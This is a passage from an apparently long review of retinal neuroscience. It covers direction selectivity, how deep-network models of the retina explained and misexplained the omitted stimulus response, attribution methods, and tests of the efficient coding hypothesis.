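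This evidence was indirect. The images did not show the synapses between these cells, so Kim and colleagues measured how much the cells' membranes touched. They took the response times from other experiments. To test the idea directly, they proposed recording from the starburst cell body while lighting different parts of a branch. If the bipolar cells supply the important delay, light near the tip should produce an earlier response than light near the cell body, even though its signal has further to travel.

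Recordings gave conflicting answers about whether excitatory inputs to starburst cells differ in timing along the branch. In 2016 Todd Stincic and colleagues reported that excitatory currents in ON starburst cells had the same time course wherever on the branch they arose. In 2017 James Fransen and Bart Borghuis reported that inputs to both ON and OFF cells differed in timing in a way that could produce direction selectivity. Later studies have mostly supported some version of this proposal. Ezra-Tsur, Amsalem and colleagues (2021) found support for varied timing in a detailed computer model. Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues (2022) also found support when they used a fluorescent sensor to observe glutamate arriving at the branches. Neither study shows that timing is the only mechanism.

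The wiring also differs between mice and rabbits, so a connection that matters in one species may not matter in the other. Huayu Ding and colleagues (2016) compared the starburst cells of the two species in *Species-specific wiring for direction selectivity in the mammalian retina*. Virgili and Marre cite their work as evidence that eye size influences which speeds direction-selective cells prefer. A rabbit's eye is larger than a mouse's, so the image of the same moving object crosses its retina faster. The direction-selective cells of the two species prefer different speeds across the retina but similar speeds across the visual field.

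### A synapse that matters only against a noisy background

Knocking out one connection at a time seemed a good way to choose between the explanations. Chen, Pei and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulus-dependent recruitment of lateral inhibition underlies retinal direction selectivity*, tested the role of inhibition with two kinds of genetically altered mice, one whose starburst cells could not release GABA and one whose starburst cells lacked working receptors for the GABA that normally inhibits them.

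The team measured selectivity as (P − N)/(P + N), where P and N are the responses to the preferred and null directions. This index is 0 when the responses are equal and 1 when the cell responds only to the preferred direction. For a bright bar on a plain dark background, stopping starburst cells from inhibiting one another did not weaken the selectivity of their branches. Without the receptors, the index was 0.71 in ON starburst cells, compared with 0.69 in normal mice, but it fell from 0.72 to 0.55 in OFF starburst cells. In the ganglion cells, the index for OFF responses fell from 0.51 to 0.26, while the ON responses did not change significantly.

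ON starburst cells seemed not to need the inhibition they receive until Chen and colleagues showed the same bar against a flickering checkerboard. The ganglion cells' ON responses stayed selective in normal mice but became much less selective in the mice without the receptors. Changing only the brightness or contrast of a plain background, which mice rarely see outdoors, did not have this effect, so the noise itself made the inhibition necessary.

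This result helps explain why earlier experiments with GABA-blocking drugs gave conflicting results, although those experiments also differed in species and in where on the cell the researchers recorded. The drugs act on bipolar and ganglion cells as well as starburst cells. The genetic changes were more selective, but Chen and colleagues could not rule out that the developing retina had compensated for them somewhere they did not check.

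### Direction selectivity without directional inhibition

If ganglion cells inherit their selectivity from starburst branches, they should lose it when the branches stop being selective. Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, using mice whose starburst cells lacked GABA receptors, which removed the inhibition between those cells. The researchers also blocked the bipolar cells' input with drugs and drove the starburst cells directly through a light-sensitive protein, which removed any timing differences between bipolar types.

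The inhibition reaching the ganglion cells stayed strongly directional with either change alone, but was nearly equal in all directions with both. An index of its directionality, calculated from eight directions, was 0.07 with both changes, compared with 0.33 in normal mice. The seven ganglion cells still fired mainly for motion in their usual preferred direction, but for a shorter time.

An edge moving in the preferred direction first reaches starburst cells that supply acetylcholine but almost no GABA, so excitation arrives before inhibition. An edge moving in the null direction first reaches cells that supply both, so excitation and inhibition arrive together. Hanson and colleagues found that in normal retinas, excitation led by the time an edge takes to travel about 30 micrometres. This lead was 30 milliseconds at 1 millimetre a second and about 12 milliseconds at 2.4 millimetres a second,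 the highest speed tested. A drug that blocks acetylcholine receptors delayed excitation by about 25 milliseconds and largely eliminated the lead.

The two mechanisms, timing and the strength of inhibition, seem to dominate at different moments. The first spikes, which depend on timing, were sharply tuned, but the direction they indicated varied from trial to trial with a spread of 16 degrees. The spread was 8 degrees at the peak of the response, when the strength of inhibition probably matters more.

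Both mechanisms depend on starburst cells, so the experiment does not show that these cells are dispensable. It also stimulated them in an unnatural way that may not have activated their voltage-gated channels, so it cannot rule out a contribution from those channels. The timing mechanism may not operate in every species. In the rabbit, most studies have found that acetylcholine and glutamate excite the ganglion cell from the same area, which would allow only a small head start, if any.

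### How much one-sided inhibition explains

Meister accepts that ganglion cell branches may themselves help detect direction, but argues that one-sided inhibition from starburst cells is "a large contributor". He thinks direction detection can in practice be understood as an asymmetric circuit between simple cells, much as Barlow and Levick imagined it. Starburst cells fit this account only if each branch counts as a separate subunit, and the account then doesn't explain why each branch prefers a particular direction.

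Hanson's result supports the 1965 scheme more than it might appear to. It showed that individual branches need not be selective, at least in those conditions. An asymmetric arrangement of excitation and inhibition remained, which is close to what the scheme proposed.

Deng and Wei (2026), in *Natural motion statistics unify direction computations*, tested more complicated motion by showing mouse retinas two overlapping striped patterns, one moving at 11 degrees a second and the other at 33. If the directions differ by 45 degrees, adding the two velocities gives a direction about 11 degrees from that of the faster pattern, while averaging the directions and ignoring speed gives 22.5 degrees. The ganglion cells followed the average. Their inhibitory input was tuned in much the same way, while their excitatory input was only weakly directional and mainly affected the timing of their firing.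 For patterns at wide angles, both the cells and their inhibition departed from the average. In natural movies, adding and averaging nearly always gave the same direction, so the difference would seldom matter outdoors.

Huang, Taylor and Protti (2026), in *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs to retinal direction selectivity*, reached a more mixed conclusion. They used a computer to inject currents into 37 mouse ganglion cells, imitating the excitation and inhibition that Taylor and David Vaney had recorded in rabbits for a 2002 paper. With the full pattern, the cells fired about 16 spikes for motion in the preferred direction and almost none for motion in the opposite, or null, direction. Without the inhibition that motion evokes, null motion produced 6.7 spikes. Giving excitation the same strength in every direction also weakened selectivity. When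 only the timing of inhibition varied between directions, the direction selectivity index was still 0.69.

Unlike recordings alone, this method can show what a given input can make a cell do. But Huang and colleagues shifted inhibition by up to 500 milliseconds, far more than the head start that Hanson's group had measured at similar speeds. Also, none of the cells that Huang's group could identify were ON–OFF direction-selective cells. Timing can clearly produce direction selectivity, but this experiment does not show that a 30-millisecond difference is enough.

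It is also unclear whether excitation in a normal retina is stronger in the preferred direction. Physiologists measure excitation by holding a cell's voltage at a level where inhibition should have no effect. They cannot control the voltage everywhere in a large branching cell, so strong inhibition during null motion can distort the result. Imaging of glutamate first suggested that excitation was not directional, but later studies found that some bipolar cell terminals are directional. The answer may also depend on the type of ganglion cell. Matsumoto, Briggman and Yonehara (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Asymmetric Excitation Supports Mammalian Retinal Motion Sensitivity*, found that ON direction-selective cells in the mouse receive excitatory inputs with different timing from different positions. Barlow and Levick had already suspected that these cells use another mechanism.

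### Why removing one mechanism at a time can mislead

There may be no single answer to how much of the selectivity each mechanism contributes. Suppose that a cell's response is its excitation minus its effective inhibition, which is the strength of the inhibition times the fraction that overlaps the excitation in time. Let excitation be 1.2 in both directions, and let strength and overlap each be 1 in the null direction and 0.4 in the preferred direction. An experimenter can remove the difference in either strength or overlap by setting its preferred-direction value to 1.

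| What still differs between directions | Preferred response | Null response | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength and timing | 1.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.04 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Timing only | 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Strength only | 1.2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 1.2 − 1 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Removing the timing difference from the intact cell lowers the index by only 0.08, which suggests that timing accounts for about 11% of the selectivity. But if the strength difference has already been removed, removing the timing difference abolishes all the remaining selectivity. Removing the strength difference likewise has little effect on the intact cell, but abolishes the remaining selectivity if the timing difference is already gone.

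Hanson and colleagues think this kind of redundancy misled physiologists about acetylcholine. For forty years, experiments had shown that ganglion cells stay direction-selective when a drug blocks acetylcholine receptors, and most researchers concluded that acetylcholine merely boosts the response. But directional inhibition was still present in those experiments and could have produced the selectivity on its own. The same problem affected work on starburst branches, where selectivity disappeared only when the team disabled two mechanisms together.

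More experiments can resolve what causes the starburst cell's outward preference, but many are needed. Chen and colleagues list five possible sources: inhibition from other cells, voltage-gated channels, the distribution of chloride transporters, bipolar inputs with different timing, and the uneven placement of excitatory synapses. Each can be intact or disabled, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the checkerboard result means researchers would have to test each combination with more than one kind of stimulus.

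## When a well-fitting model suggests the wrong mechanism

In the work on direction selectivity, researchers proposed a mechanism and then tried to disable it. Since about 2019, some have instead fit an artificial network to the retina's responses, looked for a mechanism inside the network, and proposed that the retina uses the same one. They can read the activation of every hidden unit, meaning every unit between the network's input and output. But when experimenters later investigated one effect that a network seemed to explain, they found a different mechanism.

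### A response to a flash that never came

In 2007 Greg Schwartz, Michael Berry and colleagues showed salamander and mouse retinas a regular series of flashes and then stopped it. Some ganglion cells fired a burst after the series ended, and the burst came later if the flashes had been further apart. Physiologists call this the omitted stimulus response.

Suppose a cell fires 100 milliseconds after the missing flash was due. If the flashes come every 100 milliseconds, it fires 200 milliseconds after the last one. If they come every 150 milliseconds, it fires 250 milliseconds after the last one. On a graph of the delay after the last flash against the interval between flashes, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. A cell that merely signalled the end of the flicker would always fire at the same delay, and the slope would be 0.

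The timing resembles a prediction, but a simple mechanism could produce it. *Characterization of Predictive Behavior of a Retina by Mutual Information* mentions a similar effect in the growth of slime mould after regular changes in temperature or moisture.

The burst is easy to explain, because many filters rebound when a stimulus stops, but the slope is harder to explain. In 2008 Birgit Werner and colleagues built a model with ON and OFF pathways that produced the burst, but the burst's peak did not shift correctly with the interval. Another model relied on bipolar cells that oscillate in time with the flashes, but later recordings from these cells showed no such oscillation. *Sophisticated temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells* (Schwartz and Berry, 2008) found that the response in salamanders required ON bipolar cells but not inhibition from amacrine cells.

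### A mechanism read from a network

Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, analysed a network of the kind that McIntosh's group had trained on salamander ganglion cells' responses to natural scenes. When the team tested the network with regular flashes, it produced an omitted stimulus response, although its training had included no such flashes. Its first layer repeated each of eight filters at 36 × 36 positions, for a total of 10,368 hidden units.

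To find out which units produced the burst, the team used a procedure called integrated gradients. It starts from a grey screen, to which the network gives no response, and raises the contrast of the stimulus in small steps. At each step, the change in a unit's signal is multiplied by the sensitivity of the output to that signal. Adding up the steps gives the unit's contribution:

A_c = ∫₀¹ (∂r/∂z_c)(dz_c/dα) dα

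Here r is the predicted firing rate, z_c is the signal of unit c, and α is the contrast as a fraction of its final value. The contributions of all the units in the layer add up exactly to r.

A flash that fills the screen gives every unit of one type the same signal, so the team could add up each type's contributions over all positions. That left eight numbers for each moment, one for each type, and three of them mattered. An OFF type produced the small responses to individual flashes, and two ON types produced the burst. One ON type responded early and had a long memory, so it added up several flashes in quick succession. The other responded late and only to the last flash. The early type contributed more after rapid flashes than after slow ones, so the burst peaked earlier after rapid flashes.

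Tanaka and colleagues equated the first-layer units with bipolar cells. They proposed, as a testable hypothesis, that the omitted stimulus response emerges from three bipolar pathways with different timing. For three other effects, including the burst after a moving bar reverses direction, their procedure had found circuits much like those physiologists had already proposed. They took this as confirmation of a bolder, more general claim that deep networks learn mechanisms similar to the retina's own.

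### What happened when a drug blocked inhibition

In *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells is mediated by dynamical inhibitory synapses* (2024), Ebert, Buffet and colleagues recorded from mouse retinas during series of 12 dark flashes, at rates from 6 to 16 a second. After the series ended, 143 ON cells fired. In 40 of these, the delay between the last flash and the response increased with the interval between flashes, with a slope of at least 0.7. Most of these bursts came late. At the fastest rate, with flashes 62.5 milliseconds apart, the cells fired between 142 and 483 milliseconds after the last flash.

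The team then applied strychnine, which blocks glycine, the transmitter of some amacrine cells. In the 12 cells they analysed, the burst survived but the average slope fell from 1.13 to 0.07. The cells now signalled only that the flashes had stopped. The earlier salamander study could have missed such an effect. Ebert and colleagues point out that it tested whether the burst was present, not whether its timing still followed the interval.

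The shift in timing appeared with only some of the other stimuli. A single long dark step, matched to the flash series in duration or average brightness, produced a burst without the shift. The shift remained when the team brightened the gaps between flashes to keep average brightness the same at every flash rate. It disappeared when each flash lasted half the interval, even though the flashes were just as regular.

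To explain the slope, the team built a circuit model with three inputs to the ganglion cell. Two are ON inputs, one excitatory and one inhibitory. When the flashes stop, excitation recovers slightly before inhibition does, and the ganglion cell fires in between. The third input comes from an OFF amacrine cell, which the dark flashes activate and whose inhibition delays the burst. Its synapse weakens with use, which physiologists call depression:

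dn/dt = k(1 − n) − un

Here n is the fraction of transmitter ready for release, k is the rate of recovery, and u is the rate of use, which rises with the amacrine cell's activity. Under constant use, n settles at k/(k + u). The model sets k at 10 per second, so a u of 4.3 leaves 10/14.3 ≈ 70% of the transmitter available, and a u of 1.1 leaves 90%. These figures match the model's behaviour, in which rapid flashes reduced the inhibition by about 30% and slow flashes by about 10%. The burst therefore comes early after rapid flashes and late after slow ones. When the team held the synapse's strength constant, the model's slope dropped to about 0.3.

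The drug experiment is good evidence that glycine controls the timing in mice, but the evidence for a weakening synapse is less direct. The team chose the synapse's parameters by hand to give a slope of 1, so the model's slope does not test whether the synapse weakens. They acknowledge that no available method removes the synapse's depression without changing the strength of the inhibition. A model with depression in the bipolar cells also shifted the burst, but the team rejected it because it fitted the brightness controls and the strychnine result less well. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a review of amacrine cells, accepts their explanation but notes that nobody has identified the specific cells involved.

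The team could check one of the model's predictions. Five flashes should give the synapse too little time to settle, so the slope should fall from about 1.1 to about 0.65. In recordings from one mouse, it fell from 0.84 to 0.69. The change in delay was not statistically significant at any single flash rate after correction for multiple tests, but at the fastest rate the burst was clearly smaller after five flashes than after twelve.

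That difference in size is hard to explain with a network like Tanaka's, whose input covers only the last 400 milliseconds. If a cell fires 142 milliseconds after the last flash, the input reaches back 258 milliseconds before the end of that flash, which includes at most five flashes even at 16 a second. The network's response at that moment would be the same whether there had been five flashes or twelve. The mouse retina evidently has a longer memory, but this alone does not show that the memory is in an inhibitory synapse.

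### Was the network's explanation wrong?

Virgili and Marre cite the case as an example of how a deep network can mislead even when it reproduces the phenomenon. They write that later work showed that the key component is an amacrine cell with depressing synapses. Marre also co-wrote the original paper on that work, and that paper is more cautious than the review.

One reason for the caution is that Tanaka's network imitated salamander cells, and Ebert and colleagues allow that the mechanism may differ in salamanders. Another is that strychnine acts on the whole retina. Some glycine-releasing amacrine cells inhibit bipolar cells, so the drug could have disturbed the differences in bipolar timing that Tanaka and colleagues proposed. Ebert's group suspect that the network's units combine properties of bipolar and amacrine cells. If so, the timing does depend, as it does in the network, on a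 balance between signals that changes with the flash rate, but Tanaka and colleagues assigned those signals to the wrong cells.

The network comes closer to the correct slope than Ebert and colleagues allowed. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, measured the slope in a population of model ganglion cells and found values centred near 1.

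But the network could not model a weakening synapse, because its connection strengths were fixed once training ended and only its first layer had any memory of past images. Training therefore had to produce the shift through some other mechanism, which was the only kind the analysis could find.

### Two circuits with one output

A network that included weakening synapses could still have ended up with the wrong mechanism, because the same evidence can fit several incompatible explanations, a problem called underdetermination.

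The simple model of the W3 cell, whose response is the size of a change in brightness x, has a rival with the same output:

- Circuit A is the W3 model, in which an ON unit and an OFF unit both excite the cell, so r = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).
- In circuit B, the same ON unit excites the cell twice as strongly. The other unit carries x itself, negative values included, and inhibits the cell, so r = 2 max(0, x) − x.

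| Change in brightness | Output of circuit A | Output of circuit B | Circuit B without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 − (−1) = 1 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 − (−2) = 2 | 0 |

The two circuits produce the same output for every x, so no recording of the output cell could distinguish them. But in circuit A the cell responds to dimming because an OFF unit excites it, while in circuit B, which has no OFF unit, the cell responds because its inhibition decreases.

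Integrated gradients would not reveal which circuit a retina contains. For a brightening of 1, the contributions are 1 and 0 in circuit A, and 2 and −1 in circuit B. Each pair adds up to the output and correctly describes its own circuit. An experimenter could tell the circuits apart with a drug that blocks inhibition, since circuit A would still respond to dimming and circuit B would not.

Architecture and training restrict which solutions real networks reach, so they are less free than this example suggests. Even so, the explanations drawn from the retinal networks have changed. Maheswaranathan's group, which included Tanaka, applied integrated gradients to networks of the same general design. In the 2019 explanation, the omitted stimulus response depended on one OFF and two ON pathways, but in the 2023 explanation it depended on at least two OFF pathways and one ON pathway. This difference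 may be partly in the labels, because a filter with both a positive and a negative phase can respond to both brightening and dimming.

The group also revised its explanation of why stronger flashes produce earlier spikes. In 2019, Tanaka and colleagues attributed the effect to a fast OFF pathway whose excitation a slower ON pathway cuts short, and called this explanation consistent with all existing experimental facts. In 2023, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that delayed inhibition produced the effect within the ON and OFF pathways separately. They argue that this fits older experiments better, because the effect survived in the OFF pathway when drugs blocked the ON pathway.

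### Evidence that hidden units resemble real cells

Output alone is not enough to tell which circuit produced it, but recordings from interneurons can narrow the choice. Maheswaranathan and colleagues fitted their networks only to the spikes of 26 salamander ganglion cells in three data sets. They also had voltage recordings from inside interneurons in other retinas: 7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 cells that could have been either.

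They presented the networks with the same flickering checkerboard used when recording each interneuron. In each network separately, they searched all 16 types of hidden unit at every position for the unit whose signal correlated best with each interneuron's recorded voltage. Because a search through thousands of units will always find some resemblance, they compared these matches with the best match each interneuron had among the other recorded interneurons. The hidden units matched the interneurons about as well as the interneurons matched one another.

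Chance does not easily explain this resemblance. Networks that started training from different random values developed much the same units. The units that most resembled interneurons also tended to reappear in networks fitted to other retinas. When the researchers allowed a network only a few types of unit, the types it developed first were among those that resembled real cells.

The networks' responses also depended on the training stimuli. Networks trained on white noise did not produce the omitted stimulus response and lacked the ON unit that helped generate it in networks trained on natural scenes. No network distinguished a moving object from a moving background until the researchers trained some on films of swimming fish.

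These results make it unlikely that the hidden stages are arbitrary. They are weaker evidence about mechanism, because the comparison used voltages from the cell body and unit signals from before the threshold. It tested what drives a cell but not how that cell affects the next one. Two amacrine cells with the same voltage would match the same unit even if only one had a synapse that weakens with use. Ebert's proposed mechanism is in the part of the circuit that the comparison left out.

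The researchers also caution that the network's layers do not correspond neatly to cell classes. Some amacrine cells closely matched units in the first layer, which Tanaka and colleagues had identified with bipolar cells. A hidden unit can also excite one target and inhibit another, which most retinal neurons cannot do.

### From single units to whole pathways

Later work from the same laboratories refined the analysis of the networks. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) started from the observation that a highly active unit can have almost no effect on the output. Their method first calculates each unit's contribution with a procedure such as integrated gradients. It then trains a second, small network to rebuild the pattern of contributions from a few recurring modes, which are groups of units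 that tend to act together.

In a network that classifies photographs, researchers could check the modes by removing channels (groups of units that share a filter). When they removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the modes most associated with black widow spiders, the network became much worse at recognising those spiders, but its recognition of other categories stayed largely intact. Across categories, selecting channels by contribution worked better than selecting them by activity.

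Melander and colleagues also applied the method to a retinal network with eight types of unit in each hidden layer. The feature that drove a model ganglion cell changed from moment to moment with the combination of active modes. Sometimes it was an ordinary centre and surround, and sometimes an oriented or textured pattern. They present the corresponding groups of interneurons as hypotheses for experiments. They could test the photograph network by deleting the channels, but the equivalent test in a retina would require silencing particular interneurons.

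A unit's total contribution can also obscure what the unit does. Suppose a unit raises the output by 1 through a direct connection and lowers it by 1 through an inhibitory unit. Its total contribution is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as that of a unit with no connections. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, demonstrate this cancellation in a toy network with two inputs and one hidden unit. They argue that such cancellation makes some retinal mechanisms hard to find, such as the one that keeps certain cells from responding to movement of the whole scene.

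Their method assigns a contribution to each complete path from input to output. It multiplies the sensitivities along the path's connections and adds up the result as the stimulus grows from zero. The contributions of all the paths through a unit add up to the unit's contribution. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Liu and colleagues devised a search that finds the strongest paths without calculating every path's contribution.

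They tested it on a network fitted to 36 mouse ganglion cells. The network had 16 types of unit in each of two hidden layers, so the signal could reach a ganglion cell by 256 paths (16 × 16), counting by type. Paths through a single type often carried both excitation and inhibition, which partly cancelled. The strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer types as the strongest excitatory paths and became active just as excitation peaked. Liu and colleagues suggest that the inhibition sharpens the burst rather than suppressing the cell continuously.

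At one peak in an example cell's firing, three of the 256 paths were enough to reproduce the visual feature that drove the model cell, with a correlation of 0.95. But the model's firing rate correlated with that cell's recorded rate at 0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variance (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The decomposition fully accounts for the model's output, so it explains only the part of the cell's response that the model captures.

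## Compressing the image: the efficient coding account and its tests

Knowing which pathways drive a ganglion cell does not explain why the retina has those pathways. The most developed explanation is efficient coding, the hypothesis that the retina removes redundancy so that its limited output carries as much information as possible. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) traces the hypothesis to two proposals. Fred Attneave suggested in 1954 that the goal of visual perception is to represent the incoming signal efficiently, and Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that early sensory neurons remove statistical redundancy from their input.

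The hypothesis makes no definite prediction until a theorist specifies four things:

- the objective, which is usually to maximise the information that the spikes carry about the image
- the constraints, such as a limited number of fibres or spikes
- the image statistics, meaning which images the animal sees and how often
- the type of encoder, meaning the kind of rule that turns images into responses.

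In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, Atick and Redlich (1992) made the best-known modeling choices, treating retinal cells as linear filters and describing natural scenes by the correlations between pairs of points. They argued that the retina turns the image into signals that are as statistically independent as noise allows.

### Why neighbouring pixels are redundant

*Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) defines redundancy as R = 1 − H/C, where H is the average information in a message and C is the most that a message of that length could carry. In 1987 Daniel Kersten removed pixels from digital pictures with 16 grey levels and asked people to guess the missing values. Each pixel could carry up to 4 bits, but according to Simoncelli and Olshausen, Kersten estimated from the proportion of correct guesses that it carried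 about 1.4. The redundancy is 1 − 1.4/4 = 0.65, so about two-thirds of the capacity is wasted.

Two neighbouring pixels show how a retina could transmit an image more efficiently. Let A and B be their brightness relative to the average, each with a variance of 1, and let the correlation between them be 0.9. The best guess at B from A alone is 0.9A. The error in this guess, B − 0.9A, has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If one fibre sends A and another sends B − 0.9A, the brain can recover B exactly by adding 0.9A. The second fibre has less than a fifth of the original variance to convey, so it can use fewer spikes or represent finer steps.

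A centre–surround receptive field does something similar. The surround supplies a guess at the brightness in the centre, and the cell sends the difference.

Noise changes which signal is worth sending. Suppose each receptor adds independent noise, and we score a signal by its variance divided by the variance of its noise.

- In bright light, let the noise variance be 0.01. The difference B − 0.9A then contains noise with a variance of 0.01 × (1 + 0.81) ≈ 0.018, and its score is 0.19/0.018 ≈ 10. It is worth a fibre of its own.
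- In dim light, let the noise variance be 1. The same difference scores 0.19/1.81 ≈ 0.1, so the fibre would carry almost nothing but noise. The average of A and B scores 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, which is better than the score of 1 for either pixel alone.

The best encoder therefore subtracts neighbours in bright light and averages them in dim light. More generally, Atick argues that redundancy helps distinguish signal from noise, so a noisy system should keep some of it.

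### What the theory explains

The theory accounts for the antagonistic surround and for its weakening in dim light, which physiologists have observed in the retina. Atick and Redlich calculated how contrast sensitivity should change with brightness and compared the results with measurements of human vision. Those measurements also reflect later processing in the brain, so they test the retinal part of the theory only indirectly.

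Efficient coding also gives a reason for the split into ON and OFF cells. Suppose a brightness change can take any value from −10 to +10 with equal probability. A single cell covering the whole range must fire 10 spikes when nothing changes, so that it can fire fewer for dimming and more for brightening. Its average is also 10 spikes. If an ON cell signals brightening and an OFF cell signals dimming, both can stay silent when nothing changes. Together they fire one spike per unit of change, an average of 5. The pair saves half the spikes but needs a second fibre, so the split is more efficient only if the extra spikes would use more resources than the extra fibre.

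A similar argument applies to the even spacing of cells of one type. With gaps, the cells would miss parts of the image, and with heavy overlap they would send the same parts twice. Vystrčilová and colleagues cite several studies from 2011 to 2022 that derived cell types and their mosaics from efficient coding. Other work explains the unequal numbers of ON and OFF cells by the excess of dark regions in natural scenes.

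Most of these explanations came after physiologists knew the facts. Gupta, Młynarski and colleagues (2023), in *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields*, instead used the theory to predict something most physiologists did not expect. A mouse sees dim ground below the horizon and bright sky above it, so the signal is weaker relative to the noise in the lower part of its view. The team calculated the best receptive field for each height and predicted that surrounds should get stronger and centres smaller from ground to sky. They also predicted that, at the horizon, the upper half of the surround should be stronger than the lower half.

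They then mapped 31,135 receptive fields in 11 mouse retinas. All three trends appeared in the six retinas whose orientation they could establish, and the lopsided surrounds formed a streak along the horizon. The sample was incomplete because the genetic label marked only about 40% of ganglion cells and missed nearly all the alpha cells. A strong surround might also help a mouse spot a small dark bird against the sky, which would favour the same gradient for a different reason. Still, the theory could easily have failed this test, because the dominant view was that receptive fields are uniform across the retina.

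### How much neighbouring cells repeat

A receptive field of the right shape does not show that the spikes are efficient. In *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina*, Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005) measured redundancy directly from the spikes of salamander ganglion cells. They showed four retinas a set of natural movie clips, repeating each clip at least 100 times, and compared the information from each of 1,838 cell pairs with that from each cell alone.

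Most pairs of cells were nearly independent, even when close together. In some nearby pairs, however, the shared information reached 50% of what the less informative cell conveyed. Some cells up to 500 micrometres apart also shared information, although a typical receptive field centre has a radius of only about 100 micrometres.

Small overlaps add up when a cell has many neighbours. The team estimated that a typical cell shared information with about 114 others, and that the population represented each cell's information about ten times over. For example, if each of 100 cells shared a tenth of its information with every other cell, one cell's overlaps would add up to 99 × 0.1 ≈ 10 times its own information. By the team's approximation, the 100 cells together would then convey only about as much as 10 independent cells.

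The tenfold figure is much less certain than the measurements on pairs. The team could not measure the information in a hundred cells directly, so they assumed that redundancy is spread evenly through the population. The estimate also fell from about 11 to 6 when they counted only pairs with more than 10% redundancy, instead of more than 5%.

A flickering checkerboard, which has almost no correlations, gave nearly the same estimate of redundancy as the movies. Much of the redundancy therefore came from the retina itself, where many cells respond to the same spot. Puchalla and colleagues suggested that the brain might use the repetition to correct errors or to give important signals more weight, but said it might have no benefit. They also noted that several assumptions of the 1992 theory do not hold, including linear filtering and receptive fields that tile the image.

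### Surrounds and thresholds

The 1992 theory also predicts that the retina uses the surround to remove correlations, but in recordings from salamander ganglion cells the surround played only a minor part. The stimulus was a random flicker with the long-range correlations of natural scenes. For cells 300 micrometres apart, the retina removed 92% of the correlation. Surrounds accounted for about a quarter of this reduction, noise for about 15%, and nonlinear processing for the other 60% or so, mainly through high thresholds that kept the cells silent most of the time.

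A threshold can remove correlation without any surround. Suppose an ON cell and an OFF cell receive exactly opposite signals, so their inputs have a correlation of −1. Each cell fires only when its own input is unusually high, which happens in 5% of time bins, and they never fire together. The correlation between their spikes is then (0 − 0.05²)/(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ −0.05, far weaker than the correlation between their inputs.

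The correlation between cells' spikes is an unreliable measure of efficiency. Random noise in each cell lowers the correlation but wastes capacity. Thresholds can make cells less correlated but more redundant.

High thresholds do help in another way. A cell that can fire only a few spikes communicates more reliably with rare bursts than with scattered single spikes, which could easily be noise. A typical salamander cell in these recordings averaged 1.1 spikes a second. In a simple model with that average rate, the best strategy is to stay silent 94.5% of the time and fire at 20 spikes a second for the remaining 5.5%. Real cells came fairly close to the optimum, conveying a median of 73% of the information possible at their firing rates. The evidence thus counts against the claim that surrounds produce most of the decorrelation, but supports a revised theory with nonlinear cells and a limit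 on spikes.

Vystrčilová and colleagues tested the surround's role in marmosets. In natural scenes, coarse patterns have much more power than fine ones, and a pattern twice as fine has about a quarter of the power. A filter that evens out this imbalance whitens the image, which removes the correlations between points. White noise has no such imbalance, so the theory predicts a stronger surround for natural movies than for white noise.

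The team fitted receptive fields to 172 cells from two retinas, and the surrounds were indeed stronger under natural movies in all four groups of cells. They then passed the movie through the fitted filters and measured how much they flattened its spectrum. In ON parasol cells, the filters fitted to movies produced about 10% of complete whitening, compared with 3% for those fitted to white noise. The effect was negligible in the other three groups. An artificial filter with a centre of the same size, designed to whiten the movie, produced 88%, so the size of the receptive fields does not explain why the effect was small.

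The surrounds changed in the predicted direction, but the change had almost none of the predicted effect. Vystrčilová and colleagues do not conclude that efficient coding is wrong, because thresholds and small eye movements might remove correlations instead.

### What happens when the gaze shifts

Most earlier tests used still images, films or flicker and left out the sudden eye movements that dominate natural vision. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Dimokratis Karamanlis, Tim Gollisch and colleagues included these movements by shifting photographs across three isolated marmoset retinas along paths that marmosets' eyes had followed. They recorded the four most common types of ganglion cell.

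The results differed between cell types. Neighbouring OFF midget cells were much less correlated than the points of the image they responded to, as the theory predicts. ON parasol cells were almost as correlated as the image itself, and more than 20% of the information in one cell could be redundant with that in a neighbour. OFF parasol and ON midget cells fell in between. Under white noise, redundancy was low in all four types, so an experiment using only white noise would not have revealed the difference.

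Even ON and OFF parasol cells tended to fire together, although one type prefers brightening and the other dimming. The subunit model explains how this can happen. Suppose that a gaze shift replaces a grey area with fine stripes, and that each cell has one subunit on a light stripe, where brightness changes by +1, and one on a dark stripe, where it changes by −1.

| Cell | Linear addition | Rectified subunits |
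|---|---|---|
| ON | (+1) + (−1) = 0 | max(0, +1) + max(0, −1) = 1 |
| OFF | (−1) + (+1) = 0 | max(0, −1) + max(0, +1) = 1 |

With rectified subunits, every ON and OFF cell under the stripes fires at once. A surround that sums light linearly cannot prevent this, because the light and dark stripes cancel out within it.

The data fit this explanation. Correlations between parasol cells were strongest when the eye landed on a part of the image with many edges or a lot of texture. During those fixations, a model with subunits predicted the cells' responses better than one without. The team found a similar pattern in mice. Among the most correlated mouse cell types was the transient OFF-alpha cell, which helps trigger escape from looming objects.

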